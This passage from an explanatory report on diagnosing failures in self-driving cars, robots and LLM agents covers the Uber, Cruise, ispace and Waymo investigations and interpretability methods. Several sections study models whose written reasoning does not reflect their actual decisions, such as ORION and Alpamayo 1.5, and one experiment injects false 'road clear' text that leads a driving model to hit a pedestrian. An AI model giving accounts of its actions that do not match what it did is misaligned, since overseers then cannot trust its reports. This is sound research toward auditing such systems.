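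After three rounds, UniAD's average collision rate on nuScenes had fallen from 0.31% to 0.19%. The gain was smaller for another system, VAD, which went from 0.22% to 0.20%. The researchers also compared different kinds of added data for UniAD:

| Added training data | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.31% |
| Random copies of existing scenes | 0.35% |
| Generated scenes not matched to failures | 0.31% |
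| Scenes matched to failures, without the video generator | 0.29% |
| Generated scenes matched to failures | 0.19% |

The unmatched scenes are a control, like the daylight images in the worked example. They did not help, so neither retraining nor extra data alone explains the improvement.

Ma and colleagues' case counts show that UniAD's failures fell from 22 to 14, a net reduction of 36%. They report that their method corrected 62.5% of the failures, but that figure seems to be the share that retraining did not correct. In the last round, ten of the previous 16 failures (62.5%) remained and four new ones appeared.

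The results are good evidence that UniAD needed more training scenes like the ones it failed on. They do not rule out an unsuitable algorithm, because a different network might have learned enough from the original data. They also do not show which function failed, because retraining changes the whole network and may have improved its detection, forecasting or planning.

A scene category also doesn't identify the cause of a failure. A failure labelled "weather" could have happened because rain hid a pedestrian from the detector or because the planner left too little room on a wet road. In the example Ma and colleagues publish, the expert's explanation and both of the language model's attempts attribute the failure to a slippery road. But the test only compared the planned path with the recorded positions of other objects, so tyre grip could not have affected the result.

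## What recorded internal states showed in accident investigations

Accident investigators have to start from whatever the system recorded during the accident, and the company that built the system usually holds that recording. Engineers on a test track can also run the failure again, changing one thing at a time.

### Four explanations for the Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 20 m/s (45 mph), with a safety operator in the driver's seat. In June 2018, Sparrow and colleagues offered four possible explanations:

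- Perception mistook her for something harmless, such as a plastic bag.
- Perception put her in the wrong place relative to the road.
- Reasoning forecast that she would be out of the way by the time the car arrived.
- The system recognised the hazard but left the response to the operator, because too many of its alarms were false.

They called these speculative, and said investigators would need the contents of the car's world model before, during and after the crash to choose between them.

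The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained much of that information. This table condenses the timeline in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Forecast | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path | None |
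| 5.2 | Other | Stays still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Continues along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two forecasts above | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Continues along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's path | Plans to steer around her |
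| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for 1 s |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

Outward evidence alone would have been misleading. The radar detected Herzberg 3.6 s before she became visible in the forward video, but the video suggests late detection because she appears only about two seconds before impact. The recorded plan shows that the car had begun to slow for a right turn at the next junction, although from outside it seemed to be reacting to her.

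### Which explanations survived

The perception system misidentified the woman. It never classified her as a pedestrian, or as a plastic bag. The NTSB describes no error in the system's estimate of her position that would support the second explanation.

The third explanation was close, but the software did not forecast that she was crossing at all. To predict a path, it combined an object's past positions with a typical goal for that kind of object, such as following the lane. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the past positions. Objects classed as "other" also had no goal, so it assumed they would stay where they were. The software therefore repeatedly treated a pedestrian walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history of movement.

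Perception gave her the wrong label, and the forecasting method added its own error by discarding the earlier positions where the software had detected her. Those positions could have made up for the wrong label, because they would have shown her moving towards the car's lane whether she was a pedestrian, a cyclist or something unknown. Correct labels alone might also have been enough, since the software could sometimes predict that a person would cross away from a crosswalk if it continuously classified them as a pedestrian.

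The fourth explanation covers the last 1.2 s. The forecast was correct by then, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The car was supposed to check the hazard and the operator to take over during that second, but the car did not warn her until it had passed.

Removing the delay alone would have changed little, although it looks like the most damaging entry in the timeline. The recorded speeds put the car about 22 m away and travelling at 19.3 m/s when it recognised the emergency. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², at which the car needed 19.3² / (2 × 7) = 26.6 m to stop. It had also limited how quickly braking could build up to 5 m/s³, so full braking would have taken 1.4 s to reach. When the software could not avoid a collision within its limits, it did not brake hard to reduce the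 impact. Even if it had braked immediately and as hard as these limits allowed, the car would have hit the pedestrian at roughly 15 m/s instead of 17.

A correct forecast would have made much more difference. The car was 74 m away 3.9 s before impact and could have stopped by braking at 20² / (2 × 74) = 2.7 m/s², well within its limits.

The classifications and forecasts, recorded on one clock, largely settled whether perception, reasoning or decision-making had failed. The software generated several possible paths for each object, but the record shows only one forecast at each moment. The rejected paths might have shown whether the software ever included crossing the road among the pedestrian's possible paths. Substitution tests would be needed to measure how much each function contributed to the crash. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have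 identified the pedestrian correctly and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That is some evidence that the repairs worked, but Uber had changed several parts of the system, so it does not show which change mattered.

### Why the probable cause was not a software function

The car reported no sensor or system failures, and the behaviour in the timeline mostly followed from the design. In the terms of the previous section, this looks more like an unsuitable algorithm and badly chosen settings than a coding error. But the NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, rather than any part of the software.

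That finding is based on a different recording, made by a camera facing the operator. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the centre console. She looked down again six seconds before impact and did not look up until about one second before. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The NTSB then asked why the car depended so heavily on its operator. Uber had not adequately assessed the risks of software it knew was unfinished, had supervised its operators poorly and had not done enough to prevent the complacency that automation encourages. The NTSB traced these failures to an inadequate safety culture and also criticised Arizona's oversight of testing. Fortune reported that Uber had reduced the number of operators per car from two to one less than five months before the crash,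 and that its self-driving unit had no separate safety division.

Uber's system also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever it was driving, so the Volvo system recorded nothing about Herzberg. Volvo had to simulate how that system would have responded to 20 variations of her path, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly.

These findings call for different repairs. To prevent the same failure, an engineer would change how the software handles reclassified objects, as Uber did. A second operator or a working emergency brake might also have saved Herzberg, and would have offered some protection against undiscovered software faults.

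### Why the Cruise car moved again

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, which hit her too. The Cruise car stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove about 6 m with her underneath it. Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find out why. Exponent's report is part of a filing that Cruise (2024) made to a California regulator, with many passages blacked out.

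| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian; the Cruise car is tracking both |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.3 | The software classifies her correctly for the last time |
| −0.25 | It detects something in its path and starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | The car hits her at 8.3 m/s, and the software concludes that the impact was to its side |
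| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off to pull over |
| 5.8 | The software detects a mismatch in wheel speeds and orders an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

Exponent found that the car might have been unable to avoid the first impact, because it would have had to request braking at least 0.78 s beforehand, just as the pedestrian landed in its lane. A human driver would probably have hit her too. The car's forecasting still had a weakness. Its predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian suggested that they might collide, but its planner only checked whether either path would cross the car's own. Braking between 0.78 and 0.25 s before impact could have made the collision less severe, though Exponent did not calculate by how much.

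The second movement was easier to explain. The collision software used an object's last tracked position to work out where it had hit the car. Just before impact, the relevant lidar sensors detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The tracked position was therefore wrong, and the software classified the collision as a side impact. This triggered a pullover to the outermost lane instead of the emergency stop that would have followed a frontal impact.

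The wrong conclusion was at least partly a propagated error, since it followed from a wrong position. Unlike in Tempe, the unstable classification made no difference to what happened afterwards, because the software responded to a collision with anything other than a vehicle as if it had hit a pedestrian. An investigator who looked only for the most obvious error might have focused on the classifier.

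The map also had a fault. The car was already in the outermost lane when it first stopped, so it had no need to pull over. But the edge of that lane was mislabelled on the map, so the software rejected the spot as a place to stop. If either the map or the impact location had been correct, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

Exponent calls the side-impact conclusion the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. That ranking is hard to justify for this one event, because the dragging seems to have required both. It makes more sense as a guide to repairs, since the collision software could misjudge an impact anywhere, while correcting the map fixes only one stretch of road. The US vehicle-safety regulator, NHTSA, quotes a recall notice in which Cruise attributed the problem to its "Collision Detection Subsystem". The recall covered 950 vehicles.

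The car finally stopped because one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction, not because it had identified the woman. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them.

The key evidence was the software's recorded conclusion about the impact and the tracked position on which it based that conclusion. Video shows the car stopping and moving off again, but not why. The public version of the report leaves out most of the detailed tracking data, so outsiders can follow Exponent's explanation but not check it.

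### A Moon lander that rejected a correct reading

In April 2023, a lander built by the Japanese company ispace crashed on the Moon after a descent that had gone to plan until almost the scheduled landing time. It was upright and descending at less than 1 m/s, as it should have been just above the surface, but its software estimated an altitude of zero when it was about 5 km up. It ran out of fuel before it could reach the ground, which would have taken well over an hour at that speed.

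ispace (2023) traced the error to the moment when the lander crossed the rim of a crater. The ground fell away by about 3 km, so the measured altitude rose sharply. The software compared this reading with its own estimate, found a larger gap than its designers had expected, and decided that the sensor had failed. From then on it ignored the sensor.

By that account, the sensor worked and perception failed at the step that combines measurements into an estimate. The later functions behaved sensibly for a lander about to touch down. SpaceNews reports that the altitude calculated from the lander's motion sensors had matched the laser rangefinder's readings earlier in the descent, which makes it less likely that the rangefinder was faulty all along.

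The finding depended on telemetry, the data that the lander sent to Earth by radio, because nobody could recover the wreck. The telemetry included both the measured altitude and the software's estimate. With only the estimate, engineers would have seen it reach zero too early without knowing whether the sensor or the software was wrong. Because they had both values, they could match the sudden rise in measured altitude to a real cliff on the Moon. Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, identifies the cliff as the rim of Atlas crater and notes that the rangefinder had measured the change correctly.

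The cliff accounts for about 3 km of the roughly 5 km final error, and the company's statement does not explain the rest. The estimate may have drifted further once the software stopped using the rangefinder, and the full altitude record would show whether it did.

The filter was meant to protect the lander from a faulty sensor. Uber's braking delay was meant to prevent needless emergency braking, and Cruise's pullover to get a damaged car out of traffic. Each of these safety measures did harm when its assumptions were false. ispace attributes the lander's failure to changing the landing site after it had completed the critical design review in February 2021, and to simulations that did not adequately represent the terrain on the new route. The company had missed the chance to discover the problem two years before the filter made the wrong decision during the descent.

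### Waymo and the school buses

Much less internal data is public from a current investigation of Waymo's driverless cars. US law generally requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children, but Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven past such buses. NHTSA began examining the problem in October 2025, after a media report of an incident in Atlanta the month before, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*. In December, Waymo recalled its cars to update their software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped, or began to stop, and then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

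That description concerns behaviour. It suggests that the cars had detected something they needed to stop for, but not why they stopped waiting.

On 12 January 2026, after the software update, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a bus that had its lights flashing and both stop arms extended. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

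The wrong answer clearly contributed, but it does not establish which function was at fault. Perception may have failed to recognise the signals, which would explain why the car had to ask the remote assistant. Or it may have recognised them, in which case the decision function let one mistaken reply override good evidence. The assistant may also have received a poor or outdated image. To distinguish these possibilities, investigators need the car's world model at the moment the reply arrived and the images the assistant saw. Neither is public, and the NTSB has not yet determined the cause. The other incidents may have a different explanation, since the published accounts do not specify whether a remote assistant was involved.

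A repair is hard to judge when the cause of the failure is unknown. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every affected car, and that the agency will examine the causes and whether the update was adequate. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports that schools in Austin have recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026. That may reflect a real improvement, but citations depend on someone noticing and reporting a violation, and schools close for much of the summer.

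Waymo's other recall notices vary in how much they reveal. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* attributes collisions with gates and chains to how the car detected the object or how it responded, so either perception or decision-making could have failed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane on a faster road and slowed down but did not stop, which suggests that the failure was in the response.

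In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

### Who controlled the evidence

In the three completed investigations, the company whose system had failed also supplied the internal data:

| Case | Source of internal data | Who analysed it | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Uber | NTSB | Volvo's own recorders |
| Cruise | Cruise | Exponent, hired by Cruise | Police report, inspection of the car |
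| ispace | ispace | ispace | The Moon's known terrain |
| Waymo | Not stated; Waymo is a party to the NTSB investigation | NTSB and NHTSA, still in progress | Cameras on the school bus |

Uber gave the NTSB a large set of recordings and, at the agency's request, a playback of the sensor data. Investigators built the timeline themselves and found that the car's recorded motion matched data from Volvo's factory-fitted modules. But those modules did not record the self-driving system's classifications or forecasts, so the comparison could not confirm the most important entries.

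Exponent was less independent. It inspected the car and reviewed the recording frame by frame, but it used Cruise's own viewing software, interviewed Cruise's engineers and read Cruise's own analysis of the cause. In its report, which is part of Cruise's filing, Exponent states that it cannot guarantee that the company's data were accurate or complete. Stanford CIS (2024) notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Exponent's explanation depends on Cruise's data and on passages that the public cannot read. It may still be correct, and a company trying to protect itself is unlikely to have invented the mislabelled map.

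The same filing shows how regulators can miss a fact that a company doesn't point out. It includes a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, commissioned by Cruise and its owner, General Motors, which found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met officials on 3 October. In meetings with the federal regulator and California's Department of Motor Vehicles, Cruise's staff played or tried to play the full video but did not mention the dragging, and a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later.

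Quinn Emanuel blamed Cruise's poor disclosure on poor leadership and a fixation on correcting news reports that its car had caused the original collision. Those failings do not explain the dragging itself. Neither report establishes whether Cruise's organisation also contributed to the crash, as Uber's did to its own. Exponent excluded the company's safety culture from its work, and Quinn Emanuel left safety to engineering experts.

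ispace received the telemetry, analysed it and announced the result itself. Mehta calls its media briefing unusually candid, and the company admitted mistakes in planning as well as in software. But it had a commercial reason to prefer a software explanation, because it planned to fly the same model of lander again without major changes. Independent engineers could settle any doubt if they had the altitude data.

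Outside evidence can confirm where a car was, whether a stop arm was out or how deep a crater is, but not whether the software classified a pedestrian as a bicycle at a particular moment. Investigators could test a recorded classification by replaying the raw sensor data through the same version of the software on their own computers. The company would have to give them both the data and the software, and the recorder laws described earlier do not generally guarantee that either.

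## Single neural networks with no separate functions

Investigators in Tempe could read the car's classifications and forecasts because separate parts of its software had produced them. In an end-to-end system, one trained network maps camera images to steering and braking, or to a robot arm's movements, with no separate module for detecting pedestrians. If the truck worked this way, engineers could record the input images and the output command. They could also record the network's activations, the numbers its layers pass to each other, but none of those millions of numbers is labelled "pedestrian, 50 m ahead".

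Engineers could directly answer only the questions about the sensor and the command from the six used to check a modular system. They would also have nowhere to insert a correct detection for a substitution test. Several techniques partly replace the missing records, but each can mislead engineers in a different way.

### Current driving and robot models

Many recent systems are vision-language-action models, which build on a language model that also accepts images. Most write some text about the scene before they act. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, describe three designs for driving:

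- **Alpamayo 1.5**, from NVIDIA, writes one sentence that gives a decision and its cause, such as slowing down for speed bumps. A second network then generates the path from the language model's internal state.
- **AutoVLA** writes a longer analysis, then builds its path from a fixed set of small movements, which it produces one after another like words.
- **ORION** answers a series of questions about the scene and compresses the result into a "planning token", from which a planner generates the path.

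DeepThinkVLA does something similar for a robot arm. It writes what it is about to do, then outputs the next ten movements together. Other models reason without words. The model in *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Driving* (2025) proposes actions and predicts their results in internal codes, so engineers have no written reasoning to read.

Some of these models contain more than one network, but the networks exchange activations with no defined meaning, so the boundary between them is of little help in tracing a failure to perception, reasoning or decision-making.

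### Extra outputs

Engineers can attach extra outputs to a network's inner layers and train it to produce these along with the action. One output might draw boxes around objects and another might forecast their paths. Engineers then compare these outputs with ground truth, as they would in a modular truck.

The action may not depend on the extra outputs, though. The network can use some features to draw boxes and different ones to steer. If an extra output shows the pedestrian at 50 m and the truck keeps its speed, engineers might wrongly blame the decision when the layers that plan the path never received the detection. Sometimes the design makes it clear that the action does not depend on an extra output. Manalu and colleagues excluded the model OmniDrive from their tests because its planning output does not take its written reasoning as input.

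*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with questions about which objects were affecting a car and how the car would behave if those objects changed. It also measured how closely each model's planned path matched the real one. Across the models, the correlation between question scores and path accuracy was about zero. The model with the most accurate paths ranked seventh on the questions.

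Correct answers about a scene are therefore weak evidence of good driving. But with only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be as high as 0.5. A comparison between models also doesn't show what happens inside any of them. Engineers could check whether their own truck drives badly in the same scenes where its extra outputs are wrong. Even a close match would leave some doubt, because a difficult scene could cause both errors separately.

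### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that engineers train on a network's recorded activations, without changing the network. It can find information that the network was never trained to output. The usual kind is linear. If **h** is the list of activations at one layer, the probe calculates

p = σ(**w** · **h** + b),

where σ converts any number into a probability. Training chooses the weights **w** and the constant b so that p is high when a pedestrian is in the lane and low when the lane is empty.

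In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) trained probes on simulated street scenes that were identical except for one detail, such as whether a pedestrian was present. They compared the probes' results with six small models' answers to questions about the scenes. They called a wrong answer a "perceptual failure" if the probe could not detect the detail, and a "cognitive failure" if it could.

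The models clearly encoded the presence of an object, but often not which way it was facing. The information quickly became harder to find as objects got farther away, which is worrying for a truck that needs to detect people 50 m away. But a failed linear probe shows only that the information isn't encoded linearly. The models were also tested on answering questions rather than driving.

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for forecasts inside driving models. They divided the area around the car into 64 squares and trained probes on the models' internal activations to predict which square another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. Since a probe can work out part of the answer itself, they compared these probes with ones trained on the models' raw input. In near-collisions, the models often formed useful predictions about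 the dangerous vehicle too late. These models receive the positions of other vehicles instead of camera images, so the weakness was in forecasting rather than detection.

A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) demonstrates the difference in a language model. The researchers split a probe for true and false statements into simpler features, then switched off groups of those features inside the model. Switching off features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour changed up to 27% of outputs. Switching off the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and switching off random features changed 1%.

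The "cognitive failure" label has the same weakness, because the probe may have found information in a form the rest of the model never learned to use.

### Maps of influential pixels

A pixel-influence map highlights the parts of an image that most affected the action. One way to make such a map is to calculate, for each pixel, how much the steering angle would change if that pixel were slightly brighter.

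Tate gives an early example from 2017, when researchers mapped which image features influenced NVIDIA's PilotNet, a network that steered a car directly from camera images. PilotNet barely responded to the road surface and instead responded to features that showed where the road ended. It also kept no internal representation of the terrain, so engineers had no world model to compare with ground truth.

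The map gave engineers a reason to test PilotNet on roads with indistinct edges. But it showed only which parts of the image the network relied on, not how the network interpreted them. If the truck's map highlights the pedestrian, it doesn't reveal whether the network treated her as a person or a plastic bag, or whether it predicted that she would stay in the lane or leave it.

A map based on small changes can also miss the reason for an action. Once the network has detected something in the lane with full confidence, making the pedestrian slightly brighter has no effect on its output. She may barely appear on the map even though the truck is braking for her.

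Engineers can avoid this problem by removing a whole object and running the network again. When Jeon and colleagues randomly removed vehicles from simulated traffic, their models drove worse, although an emptier road should have been easier to drive on. The models seem to have relied partly on vehicles that should not have affected their driving.

### Changing the activations

To test directly whether a network uses some information, engineers can change the activations that carry it and see whether the action changes. This is the closest equivalent to a substitution test. With a linear probe, adding

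Δ**h** = s**w** / ‖**w**‖²

to the activations raises the probe's score, **w** · **h** + b, by exactly s. Suppose the score is −2 when the pedestrian is 50 m away, which corresponds to a probability of 0.12. Adding 4 raises the probability to 0.88. If the truck now brakes, a missed detection becomes the leading explanation. If it keeps its speed, either the fault is further along or the network does not use the information in the form that the probe found.

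Jeon and colleagues used their probes to correct wrong forecasts inside the models, and the cars' plans became safer. They used another probe to read those plans from the activations, so the result is stronger evidence about the models' internal plans than about how the cars would have driven.

*Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) applies a related method to end-to-end driving models. The researchers extracted concepts that people can understand and traced how these affected the choice of path. The models often relied on learned correlations that were not causal. When the researchers modified a model's use of the extracted concepts, it replaced some risky manoeuvres with safer ones and scored better on a driving benchmark.

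These tests can mislead too. The changed activations may be a combination the network never produces by itself, so the truck might brake because the change disrupted the network. Engineers should therefore try random changes of the same size. The direction **w** may also carry other information. If most pedestrians in the probe's training images were on crossings, the change might make the network represent a crossing ahead.

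### Do models act on the reasons they state?

A network's written reasoning helps with diagnosis only if it reflects how the network chose the action. If it does, a truck's output of "keep speed, lane clear" would suggest that the fault was late detection. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning that meets this condition "faithful" and distinguishes it from "functional" reasoning, which improves the driving whether or not it describes the real decision.

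A driving model's explanations may have little to do with its own calculations if it was trained on explanations written after the fact. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) describes inferring the reasons for recorded drives afterwards, and notes that the same motion can have different causes. For *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) had a language model explain each human driver's path after showing it where the driver went. A model trained on such examples learns to write plausible explanations of human driving.

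Song and colleagues trained one model on different combinations of information and tested it in simulation:

| Information used in training | Driving score |
|---|---|
| Images, vehicle data and written reasoning | 92.38 |
| Images and vehicle data | 92.60 |
| Vehicle data only | 92.54 |
| Images and written reasoning | 79.19 |

The vehicle data were a text description of the car's speed, past positions and route. Removing them lowered the score sharply, while removing the reasoning or even the images made almost no difference. The model had apparently learned to continue the car's recent motion. When the researchers reversed the sideways part of the recorded motion, a version with further training wrote correct reasons for turning one way but planned a path the other way in every sample they checked.

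The test may have been too easy to show what reasoning can do, because continuing in the same direction is often right. Later studies instead changed the text of finished models. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, took a text that ORION had written while braking and inserted it throughout a drive on an empty road. They also tried meaningless versions:

| Text inserted | Steps where the planned distance fell | Average change over 3 s |
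|---|---|---|
| Original braking text | 81.9% | −0.44 m |
| Same words in random order | 81.4% | −0.43 m |
| The word "depicts", repeated | 90.4% | −0.85 m |

The text affected ORION's driving, but its meaning did not seem to matter. Someone who only watched the model would have concluded the opposite, because ORION's stated intentions matched its speed changes 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the situation. The text and the driving probably responded separately to the same images.

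The meaning of the text did affect Alpamayo 1.5's planned path. On the same empty road, text about a car ahead shortened the path planned for the next 2 s by 0.39 m on average, while text about accelerating lengthened it by 0.08 m. When the text about a car was inserted at every step, Alpamayo travelled 20 m less than usual in 5.9 s.

That influence is dangerous when the text is wrong. Alpamayo normally stopped for a pedestrian near the kerb, but hit the pedestrian in all four trials when the researchers inserted text saying the road was clear. The same text had no effect when a stopped car blocked the lane. Alpamayo had trained on real roads, and Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar simulated images made it rely on the text more than usual.

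On real recordings, Manalu and colleagues found a smaller effect. Rewriting Alpamayo's stated decision moved its path about 19% as much as blanking its cameras did. For AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the text or replacing it with filler generally had a larger effect than changing its meaning.

They also compared each model's stated direction with the side on which its path ended. AutoVLA's path matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes, but Alpamayo's did so in only 71 of 155, about the rate expected by chance. Alpamayo's rate may be low partly because it often describes small adjustments, such as a nudge to the left, which a bend in the road could outweigh. AutoVLA's left and right paths typically ended 7 m apart, so many of them were probably full turns.

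Chembu and colleagues found that five contradictory texts had no effect on Alpamayo 1.5, even when they withheld the camera images. This is hard to reconcile with the other results, but they tested only one scene, in which a car accelerated through a green light.

### Robots, and when words matter

*Do What You Say* (2025) uses the term "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap" for a mismatch between a robot's written plan and what its movements achieve. Two studies of DeepThinkVLA reached different conclusions about that gap.

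In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) gave the robot instructions that named the wrong object, so "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They then inserted the reasoning the model would have written for the correct instruction. This raised the robot's success rate by 47.8 percentage points, but it was still 38.0 points below normal.

*When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) checked what the gripper did after the model wrote that it would grasp or release something. The gripper moved as stated in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9% and did not move detectably in the rest. Each check covered only the next ten movements, so some of the stated actions may have been intended for later. But the written reasoning also made no detectable difference to whether the robot completed its task. In 100 attempts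 per condition, the robot succeeded 86 times with its own reasoning, 89 with correct reasoning, 90 with gibberish and 91 with none.

The difference probably comes from what other information the robot had. In Trinh and colleagues' test, the instruction was wrong and the scene allowed ten different tasks, so only the inserted reasoning identified the right one. Karnik and colleagues left the correct instruction in place, so the robot needed its own text less.

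Research on language models suggests a similar pattern. Emmons and colleagues, cited by Trinh and colleagues, studied text tasks that a model cannot solve without writing out its reasoning. Forcing a wrong step into that reasoning also changed the final answer. When a model can reach the answer another way, its written reasoning may omit what decided the answer. In a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, cited by Nguyen and colleagues, cues that the stated reasoning never mentioned shifted answers by up to 36%.

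### Using reports that may be wrong

Haugh and colleagues warn that engineers must check a system's reports about itself against its internal states, because the reporting software can also be faulty. ORION supports this warning, since its reports looked reliable until researchers changed them.

Engineers can still use an unreliable report to decide where to look first. Karnik and colleagues describe a scene in which Alpamayo planned to steer around a stopped vehicle that did not exist. An engineer who read that plan would have good reason to check perception before the planner.

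Correcting the text can also improve the driving. Karnik and colleagues trained a separate model to detect when Alpamayo's reasoning was going wrong and steer it towards better wording. An AI judge rated 90.0% of the reasoning correct, up from 75.9%. In 300 difficult simulated drives, the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. Across all 888 drives it fell only from 16.2% to 15.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

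Foutter and colleagues propose five checks on a written report:

- The description matches the images.
- The justification follows from the description.
- The decision follows from the justification.
- The path carries out the decision.
- The path also fits the justification.

A failed check suggests where to investigate, as the six questions do for modular systems. Passing all five checks does not prove that the report is faithful, because the network may have calculated the path another way and generated a consistent report alongside it.

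Engineers can test a report by changing it. Suppose the truck writes "keep speed, lane clear" when the pedestrian is 50 m away. They replace this with "brake for the pedestrian ahead" and rerun the moment. If the truck brakes, they repeat the test with the words shuffled to check that it responded to their meaning. If it did, a missed detection is a good hypothesis, which they can check with a probe. If the truck keeps its speed despite the new sentence, the original one probably didn't reflect why it kept its speed.

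### Modular and end-to-end designs compared

Modular systems are easier to diagnose because the data passed between modules have a defined meaning. If the car in Tempe had used an end-to-end system, investigators might have had only the images, a planned path and perhaps a written explanation of doubtful reliability. Repairs are also easier to confine to one part of a modular system. Engineers can replace a faulty forecaster without changing the detector, whereas retraining an end-to-end system, as CorrectAD does, can change everything it has learned.

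However, the boundaries between modules can lose information, because a module can pass on only what its output format allows. If the truck's detector outputs "pedestrian, 50 m ahead", the forecaster has no data showing that she is looking at her phone. An end-to-end network can use that detail even if no engineer thought to include it. Song and colleagues summarise the usual case for joint training as preventing errors from accumulating between modules and making the whole system easier to optimise for driving.

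An end-to-end design also rules out some faults. It has no queue between a detector and a forecaster that could overflow, and no filter like the one in Apollo that discarded valid predictions. Some failures of a modular design are hard to explain as well, because its detector is usually a neural network. Engineers who trace a collision to the detector then face the problems described in this section.

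Some systems fall between modular designs and single networks. UniAD, for example, can output detections for engineers to score, but it passes learned features to its planner instead of a readable list of objects. This preserves more information but makes the link between the detections and the planned path less certain.

A fair comparison would require planting equivalent faults in a modular and an end-to-end system that drive equally well, then measuring how long engineers take to find and repair them. Until such results exist, the argument that modular systems are easier to diagnose depends mainly on the records they make possible. An end-to-end truck could gain part of that advantage by running a separate detector only for the recorder. The detector's log would show whether the pedestrian was detectable at 50 m, but not whether the network driving the truck had detected her.

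## Agents built on language models

A software agent leaves behind far more human-readable text than an end-to-end driving network does. The agent is a program that gives a language model a task and a list of tools, such as a web search or a stock database. The model writes some reasoning and requests a tool. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again, until the model gives a final answer. This loop can run for hundreds of steps, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026). Some systems divide the task among several agents that send each other messages.

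### What to record

Practitioners surveyed for *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) wanted traces that cover reasoning steps, tool calls and changes of state. In practice, a trace should contain:

- the exact text the model received at each step, including instructions, retrieved documents and anything loaded from memory
- the model's reasoning and reply
- every tool call, with its inputs and complete result
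- every change to the agent's memory
- the versions of the model, instructions and tools, and the settings that control randomness

The model's exact input matters because the program may shorten a long tool result before passing it to the model. If the program cuts off the last row of a table, a log of the tool's full output will make it look as if the model overlooked that row. The truck's recorder caused the same problem when it logged an obstacle list that the forecaster never processed.

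Many traces contain only each agent's output. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that complete traces can make diagnosis substantially more accurate. The evidence comes from TraceElephant, a benchmark that also records each agent's inputs.

Teams can use existing software for the recording. Huo and colleagues mention Langfuse, an open-source tool that stores model calls, tool calls and delays, and OpenTelemetry, which defines a common format for such records. A long task can produce more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments), most of them irrelevant to any given failure.

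### How the three functions apply

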